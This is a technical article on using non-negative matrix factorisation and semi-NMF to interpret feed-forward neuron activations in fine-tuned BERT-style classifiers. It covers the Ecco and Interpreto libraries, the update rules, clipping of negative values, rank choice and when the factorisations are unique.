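# Non-negative matrix factorisation of feed-forward activations in fine-tuned transformer classifiers

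## Feed-forward layers, fine-tuned classifiers and additive parts

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) approximates a large table of non-negative numbers by the product of two much smaller ones. It came into wide use after 1999 for finding recurring parts in images and recurring topics in text. Since about 2018, researchers have also applied it to neural networks, where the table holds the internal values a network computes while processing an input. In transformers, the networks behind almost all current language models, those values usually come from the feed-forward layers, which produce thousands of numbers for every word. NMF condenses them into a handful of groups that a person can inspect.

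A fine-tuned classifier is a language model trained further to assign labels to texts, such as "positive" or "negative" to film reviews. Its users may want to know why it assigned a given label. An interpretable group of neurons may help explain the label, or the network may compute those neurons' activations without using them to choose it. Telling these cases apart requires some knowledge of how the network's parts connect.

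### One token's way through a block

A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described a model that became a common starting point for classifiers. Its smaller version, BERT-base, passes vectors of 768 numbers through 12 blocks in a row.

In a review that calls a film "never dull", each transformer block updates the vector of the token "dull" twice. The attention layer first computes an update from the vectors of all the tokens in the text, so information about "never" can enter the vector of "dull" when the block adds this update to it. The feed-forward layer then computes a second update from the vector of "dull" alone, and the block adds that as well. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026)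 write the vector after any block as the starting vector plus all the updates that the attention and feed-forward layers have added so far. They leave out normalisation, a rescaling step, so the sum is an approximation for a real model.

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, defines the feed-forward layer by a short formula. With its two weight matrices renamed K and V, it reads

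$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = f(xK + b)\,V + c$$

Here x is the token's vector, K expands it into a much longer list, and f is a non-linear function applied to each number in that list separately. V projects the result back to the original length, and b and c are constants. The original transformer expanded 512 numbers to 2,048 and used ReLU for f, which turns every negative number into zero. BERT-base expands 768 to 3,072 and uses GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU whose output can go as low as about −0.17.

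Each of the 3,072 numbers that come out of f belongs to one neuron. A neuron activation is the value of one feed-forward neuron on one token, taken after f. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, rewrote the layer neuron by neuron, dropping the constants:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} a_i v_i, \qquad a_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

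The vector k_i holds neuron i's input weights, and v_i is its output vector, again 768 numbers long. The better x matches k_i, the larger the activation a_i, and the more of v_i the layer adds to the token. The output vectors stay fixed after training, so only the activations vary from text to text, and they determine the layer's output.

Another reason to work with neurons rather than the 768-number running sum passed between blocks is that f acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons meaningful axes. No comparable operation singles out the coordinates of the running sum, as Barez and colleagues point out, so a concept may lie along any direction there.

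Feed-forward layers also hold much of the model's weights. Vijayakumar (2023), in *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, puts them at 8d² weights per layer, where d is the vector width, or two-thirds of the total. That share applies to the weights inside the blocks. In BERT-base as a whole, feed-forward layers hold roughly 57 million of the 110 million parameters, because the table of token vectors takes up a good part of the rest. Yet Vijayakumar's search of conference papers from 2018 to 2022 found only seven that analysed these layers at the level of neurons.

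### Why single neurons are hard to read

BERT-base has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, 3,072 in each of its 12 layers, and reading them all would take a long time. Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2, a generative model of the same dimensions. They asked graduate students to inspect the 30 vocabulary items that a neuron's output vector promotes most and to name any pattern among them. Each neuron took 8.5 minutes on average. At that rate the whole model would take over 5,000 hours, and the team sampled 120 neurons. In that sample, 37% of the top items fitted some concept, against 16% for random vectors. The neurons therefore carry readable content, but most of the items went unexplained. The team thinks its annotators missed patterns because they saw the words without context.

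Many neurons also duplicate one another. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) reports a finding that 85% of the neurons in pre-trained models are redundant. That percentage may not hold for feed-forward neurons alone, because the survey counts any single dimension of any component's output as a neuron, including each of the 768 numbers that a block passes on.

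A worse problem is that one neuron may respond to several concepts. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) treat them as a main reason researchers gave up on the neuron as the basic unit of explanation. A popular explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis, and that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

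The documentation of the *NMF* tool in Ecco, an open-source library for examining transformers, adds that neurons fire sparsely, so most activations on any given text are close to zero. If many neurons serve the same function and one neuron serves several, it makes sense to analyse them in groups that can overlap.

### How a language model becomes a classifier

BERT is first pre-trained on text without labels. Devlin and colleagues hid 15% of the tokens in 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia and trained the model to guess them. They also trained it to judge whether one passage follows another. Fine-tuning then continues training from the resulting weights on labelled examples. For sentiment, Devlin and colleagues used SST-2, which has about 67,000 sentences from film reviews marked positive or negative, and BERT-base reached 93.5% accuracy.

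Fine-tuning in this style changes every weight in the model, including those in the feed-forward layers. The neurons of a fine-tuned classifier are therefore adjusted versions of the pre-trained neurons. Even an easily interpreted group of them, such as one that responds to past-tense verbs, may be left over from pre-training and have no part in the sentiment task.

The only new piece is the classification head, the small network that turns the model's final representation into label scores. Devlin and colleagues place a special marker token in front of every text and let the head read the final vector of that token and nothing else. If C is this vector and M the head's weight matrix, with one row of 768 numbers per label, then the label probabilities are

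$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(C M^{\top})$$

where softmax turns scores into positive numbers that sum to one. For two labels the head has 1,536 weights, next to 110 million in the model beneath it. Some implementations insert another layer before M, which changes little for present purposes.

Many classifiers built on BERT and its relatives share this first-token readout, and it has a consequence that is easy to miss. Whatever the word "dull" contributes to the label must reach the marker token through an attention layer. After the last attention layer there is no such route left. In the final block, then, the feed-forward activations on every token except the first have no effect on the label whatever. A group of neurons in that layer may respond beautifully to insulting adjectives and still be irrelevant to the decision. (Some classifiers average the final vectors of all tokens instead, and there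 the argument does not apply.)

### Parts that add up

To apply NMF, an analyst runs one or more texts through the model and collects the activations in a matrix A, with one row per token and one column per neuron. NMF approximates it as

$$A \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0, \quad H \ge 0$$

If A has n rows and m columns, W has n rows and r columns, and H has r rows and m columns. The number r is the rank, and the analyst chooses it. Entry by entry, the activation of neuron j on token t is approximately

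$$A_{tj} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} W_{tk} H_{kj}$$

One row of H together with the matching column of W makes a component. The row holds the neuron weights, which give each neuron's share in the group, and the column holds the token weights, which give the strength of that group on each token. An invented case with three tokens, four neurons and rank 2 shows the idea:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 3 \\ 4 & 2 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

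The first two neurons rise and fall together, as do the last two. The first token activates one group, the second token activates the other, and the third combines the first group at double strength with the second at single strength. Real tables are less regular. A 200-token review gives 614,400 activations in one layer of BERT-base, and a rank-10 factorisation replaces them with 32,720 numbers, so much of the detail is lost.

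Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung gave the classic argument for forbidding negative numbers in 1999, using 2,429 images of faces, each 19 by 19 pixels. Principal component analysis (PCA), which describes data by perpendicular directions in order of how much variance each explains, produced 49 components that resembled whole faces. PCA can subtract components as well as add them, so it can rebuild a face from whole-face patterns whose errors cancel. NMF can only add, so once a component has put a dark patch on a face, no other component can remove it. To be useful for many faces, a component therefore needs to contain only what those faces share. Lee and Seung's 49 NMF components were versions of mouths, noses and other local features, which add up to a face.

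Lee and Seung also factorised word counts from encyclopedia articles. The word "lead" appeared in two separate components, once with "copper" and "steel" and once with "person" and "rules". This is encouraging for work on polysemantic neurons, since a neuron, like a word, can belong to more than one group. But Lee and Seung did not claim that the non-negativity constraint always finds parts, and they expected it to struggle with objects seen from very different angles. The factorisation of a given table is also not generally unique.

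For a feed-forward layer, the neuron takes the place of the pixel and the token takes the place of the face. Substituting the factorisation into the layer's formula gives, for token t,

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x_t) \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} W_{tk} \Big( \sum_{j=1}^{m} H_{kj} v_j \Big)$$

Each component therefore has an output vector, the weighted sum of its neurons' output vectors. Unlike the parts of a face, two components can cancel in their effect on the label. Their activations only add, but the output vectors v_j contain both positive and negative numbers, so the components can push a token in opposite directions.

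NMF is often compared with two other methods. Independent component analysis (ICA) models the data as a mixture of hidden sources that are as statistically independent as possible. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to represent activations using a few features from a large learned set.

### From image networks to language models

NMF became familiar as a way to analyse network activations through work on vision. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), Olah and colleagues applied it to GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They arranged a layer's activations in a table with a row for each image position and a column for each detector. They wanted an explanation on a "human scale", because tens of thousands of neuron values are too many for anyone to take in. NMF suited these activations because ReLU leaves none of them negative. In their experience, it produced more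 meaningful groups than unconstrained factorisations did, but reconstructed the activations less accurately. The groups were specific to one image, so each new image needed its own factorisation.

The same article cautions that what the groups describe depends on which table is factorised. Factorising activations produces groups that summarise what the network detected. Summarising what caused its answer requires factorising attributions, which estimate how much each neuron contributed to the output.

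Other fields adopted the method. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used it on a chess-playing network, with the 64 squares of the board as rows and 256 channels as columns. Jay Alammar first applied it to language models in a 2020 blog post, then built it into the Ecco library. *Ecco* (2021) illustrates it by reducing 18,432 feed-forward neurons to ten components. When Sajjad and colleagues surveyed the field, they found only that blog post applying matrix factorisation to language models. They classed the method as local (it explains one input at a time), dependent on a human interpreter, and unconnected to the model's prediction. *TASTY* (2023) later applied it to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, two BERT-style models for program code. These applications all factorised activations, so the caution from the vision work applies to them too.

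Sharkey and colleagues write that PCA and NMF are "no longer predominant" for decomposing language models. They give superposition as a key reason, because these methods cannot find more directions than there are neurons, whereas sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can. This is a serious objection if the aim is a full inventory of a model's features. It matters less if the aim is to summarise one film review in ten groups, although rare features will then be hidden within those groups. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports "mixed success" with SAEs on feed-forward layers, where many features never activated on any text.

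Factorisation has since partly returned in a modified form. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) uses semi-NMF, which keeps token weights non-negative but allows negative neuron weights, because activations in current language models often take both signs. BERT's GELU activations are a mild case of this problem, since their negative values are small. Barez and colleagues call classical NMF unsuitable for neural network activations because of these mixed signs. They report that semi-NMF has matched SAEs in small evaluations, while systematic large-scale comparisons remain scarce.

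## How the components are computed

To compute components from a text, Ecco records the feed-forward activations, joins the chosen layers into one table, replaces negative values with zero, and factorises the table with the NMF routine from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. Ecco's code fixes several settings that affect the result.

### From a text to a table

The analyst first loads a model with activation recording switched on. Ecco requires the model's type, the name of its table of token vectors, and the name of the layer to record. The library stores these details for common models, and the analyst can supply them for any other, such as a classifier fine-tuned in-house. In the example configuration for GPT-2, the layer to record is the output projection, the matrix V in the feed-forward formula. The inputs to V are the outputs of f, so recording here captures each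 neuron's value after the non-linear function. For BERT, Alammar likewise takes the values after GELU.

Ecco loads BERT-type models with a general-purpose loader that leaves out the classification head. The 12 blocks keep their fine-tuned weights, so the activations are the same as the classifier's, but the run doesn't produce a predicted label. To compare components with the classifier's predictions, the analyst has to run the complete classifier separately on the same texts.

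The analyst then runs the text through the model once. According to Ecco's *Language Model* page, the library records activations from every layer unless the analyst lists particular ones. The result is a four-dimensional array indexed by text, layer, neuron and position in the text.

NMF needs a two-dimensional table, so Ecco places the layers end to end, and neurons from layers 3 and 9 become columns of the same table. It also places the texts end to end, so the tokens of the second review follow those of the first. With all 12 layers of BERT-base, each token's row has 36,864 entries. Ecco counts from 0, so column 7,000 holds neuron 856 of layer 2.

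Two details of Ecco's code can spoil the table without warning. First, if the analyst names a lowest layer but no upper limit, the code uses the number of texts as the limit instead of the number of layers. A request for layer 3 and above on a batch of eight texts then returns layers 3 to 7, while the same request on a single text stops with an error. Second, shorter texts in a batch receive filler tokens at the end to make all the texts equal in length, and Ecco leaves the filler rows in the table, so a component may describe only filler.

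Ecco next sets every negative activation to zero. A comment in the code gives the reason: GPT-2 uses GELU, which lets small negative values through. The clipped table then goes to scikit-learn with these settings:

| Setting | Value in Ecco | Can the user change it through Ecco? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of components (rank) | 10, or the number of tokens if that is smaller | Yes |
| Starting values of W and H | Random | No |
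| Random seed | 0 | No |
| Maximum number of iterations | 500 | No |

Because the seed never changes, the same table gives the same components every time. Repeating the analysis in Ecco therefore doesn't show how much the components depend on the random start. To test this, the analyst can run scikit-learn directly with other seeds on the clipped table, which Ecco keeps.

### The objective and the update rules

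The routine looks for the W and H whose product comes closest to the table in squared error:

$$\min_{W \ge 0,\; H \ge 0} \; \lVert A - WH \rVert_F^2 \;=\; \sum_{t}\sum_{j} \Big( A_{tj} - \sum_{k=1}^{r} W_{tk} H_{kj} \Big)^2$$

The objective given in the scikit-learn manual page for *sklearn.decomposition.NMF* is half this error plus optional penalties, which Ecco leaves at zero. Halving the error does not change which matrices minimise it.

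Squaring the reconstruction errors gives large activations most of the influence. If WH reconstructs an activation of 5 as 2.5, the total error grows by 6.25, whereas reconstructing an activation of 0.5 as 0 adds only 0.25. Ecco does not rescale the neurons' activations before factorising them, so a few very active neurons can largely determine the components.

No formula gives the best W and H directly. Davenport and Romberg (2017) point out in their lecture notes that the problem is also non-convex, so a method that only moves downhill may stop somewhere other than the lowest point. If one matrix is held fixed, however, finding the other is a convex problem (least squares with no entry allowed below zero). Most algorithms therefore alternate between improving H with W fixed and improving W with H fixed.

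Lee and Seung published the best-known rules of this kind in 2001, the multiplicative updates:

$$H \leftarrow H \odot \frac{W^{\top}A}{W^{\top}WH}, \qquad W \leftarrow W \odot \frac{AH^{\top}}{WHH^{\top}}$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the division is also entry by entry. For the weight of token t on component k, the numerator measures how strongly the token's real activations overlap with the component's neurons, and the denominator measures the same overlap for the current reconstruction. The update multiplies the weight by this ratio, so the weight grows when the real overlap is larger and shrinks when the reconstruction's overlap is larger.

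These rules are a form of gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step in the direction that lowers the error fastest. For W, such a step has the form

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta \odot \left( AH^{\top} - WHH^{\top} \right)$$

where η sets the size of the step for each entry. The subtraction in the bracket can push an entry below zero. Lee and Seung chose η = W / (WHHᵀ), entry by entry. With that choice the subtracted part becomes exactly W, which cancels the W in front, and only the multiplication remains. The table A has no negative entries, and W and H start out positive, so every numerator and denominator is a sum of products of non-negative numbers. Multiplying a non-negative weight by a non-negative ratio can never give a negative weight.

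Each update multiplies the current weight by a factor, so a weight that reaches zero stays at zero. The starting values must therefore all be above zero.

Textbook accounts of NMF often present these rules, but Ecco does not run them. It names no algorithm, so scikit-learn falls back on its default, coordinate descent, which solves for one weight at a time:

$$W_{tk} \leftarrow \max\!\left( 0,\; W_{tk} + \frac{\sum_j \left( A_{tj} - (WH)_{tj} \right) H_{kj}}{\sum_j H_{kj}^2} \right)$$

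The fraction is the change that would minimise the error if all other weights were held fixed. If this change would make the weight negative, the algorithm sets the weight to zero. A later step can raise the weight from zero again, which the multiplicative rule cannot do. The algorithm stops after 500 iterations, or sooner if progress falls below a tolerance of 0.0001.

The Kempner Institute's *Non-Negative Matrix Factorization (NMF)* page documents Overcomplete, a library for decomposing network activations that offers four NMF algorithms. The default is similar to coordinate descent but updates a whole component at once, and according to the page it usually gives the best reconstruction. All four algorithms optimise the same objective but can produce different components, so reports of NMF analyses should name the algorithm as well as the rank.

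### A worked example

Four tokens and four neurons are enough to follow the arithmetic. The table on the left has an exact factorisation of rank 2:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 4 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first token's activations equal the component (2,1,0,0), and the second token's equal twice that component. The third token's equal the component (0,0,1,3), and the fourth token's equal the sum of the two components.

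Suppose the two parts are already known and the algorithm computes only the token weights, which all start at 1. For the second token, the real activations (4,2,0,0) overlap with the part (2,1,0,0) by 4·2 + 2·1 = 10. The token's current reconstruction, (2,1,1,3), overlaps with the same part by 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. The update multiplies the weight by the ratio of these overlaps, 10/5 = 2, so the weight rises from 1 to 2. For the part (0,0,1,3), the real overlap is 0 and the reconstruction's is 10, so the weight drops to 0. The same calculation for the other tokens gives every weight in the matrix above after a single update.

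Coordinate descent reaches the same weights in one round. Both methods are this quick only because the two parts share no neurons and were known in advance. In a real layer, the parts share neurons and the algorithm has to find both matrices together, which takes many rounds.

### Reading the token curves and the neuron weights

Ecco draws each column of W as a small curve that runs along the text. In the example, the curve for (2,1,0,0) has the heights 1, 2, 0, 1, and the curve for (0,0,1,3) has the heights 0, 0, 1, 1. When the user points at a curve, Ecco colours the tokens, with a darker shade for a higher weight. The analyst then tries to name what the dark tokens have in common. One curve in Alammar's demonstration, for instance, peaks on pronouns.

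Heights can be compared within a curve but not between curves. Doubling a column of W and halving the matching row of H leaves their product unchanged, so a curve may be tall only because its component has small neuron weights. Multiplying each token weight by the sum of the component's neuron weights makes the curves comparable, because each value is then the total activation that the component contributes to that token. In the example, this gives 3, 6, 0, 3 for one component and 0, 0, 4, 4 for the other.

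For batches of texts, reading the weights directly is safer than relying on Ecco's visualisation, because the display function takes only the chosen text's tokens but passes on the weights for the entire batch.

The display omits the neuron weights. They are stored under the name "components_" in the scikit-learn model that Ecco keeps, while Ecco uses the name "components" for the token weights. To find which neurons make up a group, an analyst sorts the group's row of H and looks at the largest entries.

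A neuron can have a large entry in a component because it is very active, even if it also belongs to other components. In the example, neurons 3 and 4 belong only to the same component, but neuron 4 has a weight of 3 and neuron 3 a weight of 1 because neuron 4 is three times as active. To measure how exclusive a neuron is, the analyst can calculate the share of its total activation over all tokens that comes from each component. For both of these neurons, 100% comes from one component.

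### Choosing the texts

Ecco's interface suits the study of one text at a time. The components then describe how that text divides up, which may follow its particular words, its topic or just position in the passage. Each text has its own components, so the third component of one review has no link to the third component of another.

With a corpus, the same components are fitted to many texts, so the quirks of one review affect them less. A corpus also makes it possible to hold H fixed and compute token weights for a new text, which is called encoding in Overcomplete. However, a corpus needs more memory. At four bytes per number, the activations for a thousand reviews of 200 tokens take up about 2.5 gigabytes for one layer of BERT-base and about 29 gigabytes for all 12 layers.

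The choice of corpus also affects the components. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* applied semi-NMF to the generative models Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, using 200 sentences that a language model wrote about 20 concepts from a public catalogue, ten for each concept. Each concept appears repeatedly in these sentences, so a factorisation has a good chance of finding it. In ordinary film reviews, rarer concepts would have much less influence on the squared error.

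A row can also represent a word or a sentence. Interpreto, a newer library for explaining language models, offers rows for single tokens, words, sentences, or only the marker token at the start of each text, according to its *Cockatiel* documentation page. To combine tokens into a word or sentence, the library can take the sum, mean or maximum of their activations. In a long sentence, the mean dilutes a strong activation from a single word, while the maximum preserves it but discards smaller values from the other words.

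### Choosing the layers

If the factorisation covers a single layer, each component has one output vector, computed from that layer's matrix V. Factorising all layers together allows a component to link neurons that fire together at different depths, but gives it a separate output vector for every layer. These vectors cannot simply be added up, because later layers depend on the outputs of earlier ones. Joining layers also lets those with the largest activations dominate the squared error.

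In the last block of a classifier that reads its label from the marker token, only the marker's row affects the label, and each text has only one such row. Given only that row, Ecco would allow a single component, which would be a copy of the row. A useful factorisation of this layer therefore needs the marker rows of many texts. In earlier blocks, the rows of the other tokens are worth keeping too.

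### Choosing the rank

Ecco's default rank is 10, and its documentation suggests 32 for a small version of GPT-2 with about 18,000 neurons.

If the rank is too low, separate groups merge. In the four-token example, the best single component is roughly (0.79, 0.40, 0.15, 0.44), a blend of all four neurons. It leaves about a third of the table's sum of squared entries unexplained. It also reconstructs the third token, (0, 0, 1, 3), as about (1.2, 0.6, 0.2, 0.6), which puts most of the activity on neurons that were silent.

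If the rank is too high, the extra components need not correspond to anything. A rank-2 factorisation already rebuilds the example exactly, so a third component cannot reduce the error. The algorithm might still give the fourth token a component of its own, (2,1,1,3), which would hide that this token is a combination of the other two components.

Ecco allows at most as many components as tokens. At that limit, each token can have its own component, so the reconstruction is perfect but the factorisation condenses nothing. A ten-token sentence reaches the limit at Ecco's default of ten components. Short texts therefore need a much lower rank, or must be factorised together as a corpus.

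The error alone is not enough to choose the rank, because adding a component never raises the lowest achievable error. A common approach is to plot the error against the rank and look for the point where further components reduce it only slightly. The readability of the components can also guide the choice. In most layers, the semi-NMF team's components matched their descriptions better as the rank rose from 100 to 400. In layer 12 of Gemma 2, the match got worse, and the team suspects that the rank exceeded the number of meaningful concepts there.

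### What clipping discards

Ecco sets negative activations to zero. This has no effect on ReLU networks, which have no negative activations. In GELU networks, every neuron with a negative input has a slightly negative activation, so clipping changes many entries by a small amount.

The small amounts can add up. If 2,500 of a layer's 3,072 neurons each have an activation of −0.1 on some token, the squares of those activations sum to 25, the same as the square of a single activation of 5. Whether this affects the layer's output depends on the neurons' output vectors, which may cancel or reinforce one another.

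Clipping also gives a neuron just below its threshold the same activation, zero, as a neuron far below it. Their activations differ before clipping because GELU reaches its lowest value when a neuron's input is about −0.75 and returns almost to zero for strongly negative inputs.

The reconstruction error from scikit-learn does not include the information lost by clipping negative activations to zero, because it compares WH with the clipped table. An analyst can measure the effect of clipping separately by running the classifier with its negative activations set to zero and counting how many predicted labels change. If many change, the components describe a somewhat different model from the one in use, even if WH fits the clipped table well.

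### Semi-NMF

Semi-NMF avoids clipping, because it drops the non-negativity constraint on the neuron weights:

$$A \approx WH, \qquad W \ge 0, \quad H \text{ unrestricted}$$

A component can now include neurons whose activations fall when others rise. For example, the row (2, 1, −0.15, 0) describes a group in which the third neuron's activation goes below zero whenever the first two fire.

*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* gives the updates, which it takes from earlier work by Ding, Li and Jordan. Since H has no restriction, its best value for a fixed W comes from ordinary least squares in one step:

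$$H \leftarrow (W^{\top}W + \lambda I)^{-1} W^{\top}A$$

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant that keeps the inverse stable. The token weights still need a multiplicative rule, but AHᵀ and HHᵀ may now contain negative numbers. The rule splits each of them into a positive part [X]₊, which keeps the positive entries, and a negative part [X]₋, which keeps the sizes of the negative ones:

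$$W \leftarrow W \odot \sqrt{\frac{[AH^{\top}]_+ + W[HH^{\top}]_-}{[AH^{\top}]_- + W[HH^{\top}]_+}}$$

All four terms are non-negative, so W stays non-negative for the same reason as before. If A and H have no negative entries, the negative parts vanish and the update becomes Lee and Seung's rule for W with a square root over the multiplying factor, which makes each step smaller.

The team limited the number of neurons in each component, adapting earlier work by Robert Peharz and Franz Pernkopf. After each step, it kept only the largest 1% of neuron weights in each component, by absolute value, and set the rest to zero. For GPT-2, whose layers are narrower, it kept 5%, or about 150 of 3,072 neurons. Without such a limit, every neuron could have a non-zero weight in every component, and the groups would be hard to interpret. The team also rescaled each component's token weights to a fixed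 length, which fixes the relative scale of W and H.

Semi-NMF can be slow to converge. From random starting values, runs on Llama 3.1 needed 3,325 iterations on average, with wide variation between runs. Starting from clusters of similar activations cut the average to 1,484 and produced components with similar scores. The paper's appendix describes the random start as drawing token weights uniformly between 0 and 1 and neuron weights from a normal distribution. The main text swaps these distributions, which would give some token weights negative starting values, so the appendix version is the better one to use.

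Semi-NMF loses part of NMF's appeal because one component can raise a neuron's activation while another lowers it, so part of a group of neurons may not show in the activations at all. The analyst can still rely on the token weights, which are non-negative, so a token expresses a component either to some degree or not at all.

### Gated layers

Many current language models use a gated feed-forward layer, which has two input matrices. Each neuron then has two vectors of input weights, g_i and k_i, and its activation is a product:

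$$a_i = f(x \cdot g_i)\,(x \cdot k_i)$$

The factor f(x·g_i) is the gate, and the other factor is a weighted sum with no lower limit. If the gate is 2 and the sum is −1.5, the activation is −3, far below anything GELU alone can produce. Clipping would set this activation to zero, even though it makes the layer subtract three times the neuron's output vector from the token.

Semi-NMF can represent these large negative values, but positive activations remain ambiguous. An activation a is positive when the two factors multiplied to produce it are both positive or both negative. These are different states of the neuron, and an analyst who looks only at a is likely to mix them up.

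The analyst also has to decide where to record activations. The output matrix V multiplies the product, so the formula for a component's output vector holds only if the table contains the products. Values recorded after f but before the product is formed describe only the gates. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* mentions gating in a footnote but omits it from its formulas. BERT-base has no gates, so this matters only for classifiers built on newer models.

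### How Interpreto treats negative values

Ecco clips negative activations to zero without telling the user. Interpreto's NMF classes raise an error if any activation is negative, unless the user turns on the force_relu option, which clips them and is off by default. The library repeats this check when the user encodes new texts with components it has already learned. Almost any text will trigger the error with a GELU model, so the user has to choose explicitly whether to clip.

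Clipping can discard more information in Interpreto than in Ecco, because the two libraries usually factorise different activations. The sizes in Interpreto's documentation are those of the vector that passes between blocks. GELU does not act on that vector, so it can have large negative entries, and force_relu sets these to zero along with the small negative ones.

Interpreto also has a semi-NMF class, which needs no such option. It relies on Overcomplete, whose documentation reverses the usual definition. The Kempner Institute's *Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization (Semi-NMF)* page allows negative token weights but keeps the neuron weights non-negative, so components can be subtracted as well as added. Users who want non-negative token weights should check the signs in the fitted matrices before interpreting them.

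## What the mathematics guarantees, and what it leaves open

An NMF run returns one pair of matrices, W and H. Other pairs may reproduce the same activations just as well, in which case the components an analyst sees depend partly on chance. Even if only one pair fits, its components may have no influence on the classifier's label. A few lines of algebra largely settle both questions.

### One table, two factorisations

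Suppose three tokens have the activations (2,1,3), (1,2,3) and (1,1,2) on three neurons. This table has two exact rank-2 factorisations:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 3 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 \\ 1 & 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ \tfrac13 & \tfrac13 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 3 \\ 1 & 2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

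With the parts (1,0,1) and (0,1,1), every token mixes both components. Neuron 1 belongs only to the first component, neuron 2 only to the second, and neuron 3 to both. With the parts (2,1,3) and (1,2,3), the first two tokens each express a single component, and all three neurons belong to both components. We call the first the "mixed-token factorisation" and the second the "pure-token factorisation".

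An analyst who saw only the mixed-token factorisation would report that the first token combines two features, while one who saw only the pure-token factorisation would report that it has one. Both factorisations have zero reconstruction error, so an analyst cannot use that error to choose between them.

There are infinitely many other factorisations. In every row of the table, the third entry is the sum of the first two, so the parts must have the same property. Any parts of the form (1, s, 1+s) and (t, 1, 1+t) work if s and t lie between 0 and ½. Setting both to 0 gives the mixed-token factorisation, and setting both to ½ gives the pure-token one, apart from a factor of 2.

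Vavasis (2007), in *On the complexity of nonnegative matrix factorization*, describes all the alternatives at once. If the number of components equals the ordinary rank of the table, every exact factorisation has the form

$$A = (WQ^{-1})(QH)$$

for some invertible matrix Q that leaves both factors non-negative. In the example, the Q with rows (2,1) and (1,2) turns the mixed-token factorisation into the pure-token one. A Q that only reorders or rescales the components changes nothing of interest, and mathematicians still call such a factorisation unique.

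### When the components are unique

A token is pure if it expresses only one component, and a neuron is exclusive if it belongs to only one. Gillis and Rajkó (2022) state in *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that a rank-2 factorisation is unique if and only if each component has a pure token and an exclusive neuron. The mixed-token factorisation has exclusive neurons but no pure tokens, and the pure-token factorisation has pure tokens but no exclusive neurons, so neither meets this condition. The four-token example used earlier to illustrate the update rules does meet it, so its two components are the only possible ones.

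At higher ranks, the factorisation is still unique if every component has both an exclusive neuron and a pure token, though this condition is no longer necessary. The exclusive neurons ensure that QH can be non-negative only if Q is, and the pure tokens ensure that WQ⁻¹ can be non-negative only if Q⁻¹ is. A non-negative matrix whose inverse is also non-negative can only reorder and rescale the components, so the factorisation is unique up to those changes.

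NMF gives a unique decomposition if the data include a pure example of each feature and the analyst also requires the factorisation to contain pure tokens. The parts must then be the most extreme rows of the table, here (2,1,3) and (1,2,3). Ordinary NMF does not impose the second requirement, and short summaries of this result tend to omit it. Barez and colleagues, crediting Donoho and Stodden, write that NMF guarantees a unique decomposition under assumptions such as at least one sufficiently "pure" example of each feature. The pure-token factorisation is a counterexample, since it has a perfectly pure token for each component and still has infinitely many alternatives.

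The original paper has different conditions. Donoho and Stodden (2003), in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, consider a collection of images in which P parts each take one of A positions. They set three rules:

1. Each image x is a sum $x = \sum_{q=1}^{P}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\alpha_{q,a}\,\psi_{q,a}$, where ψ_{q,a} is the picture of part q in position a, and neither the weights α nor the pictures ψ contain negative numbers.
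2. For every part q and position a, some pixel equals 1 in ψ_{q,a} and 0 in the picture of every other part and position.
3. The collection contains all A^P images, so the parts appear in every combination of positions.

From these rules they conclude that any exact factorisation with A·P components must recover the pictures ψ, apart from order and scale. In a feed-forward layer, the second rule requires exclusive neurons. None of the rules requires a pure example. Their test collection, Swimmer, contains none, because each of its 256 images shows a stick figure with all four limbs, each in one of four positions. Lee and Seung's algorithm nevertheless found all 16 limb positions. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018), a later review, also lists two requirements in its summary of this work, namely separability of one factor and a certain pattern of zeros in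 the other.

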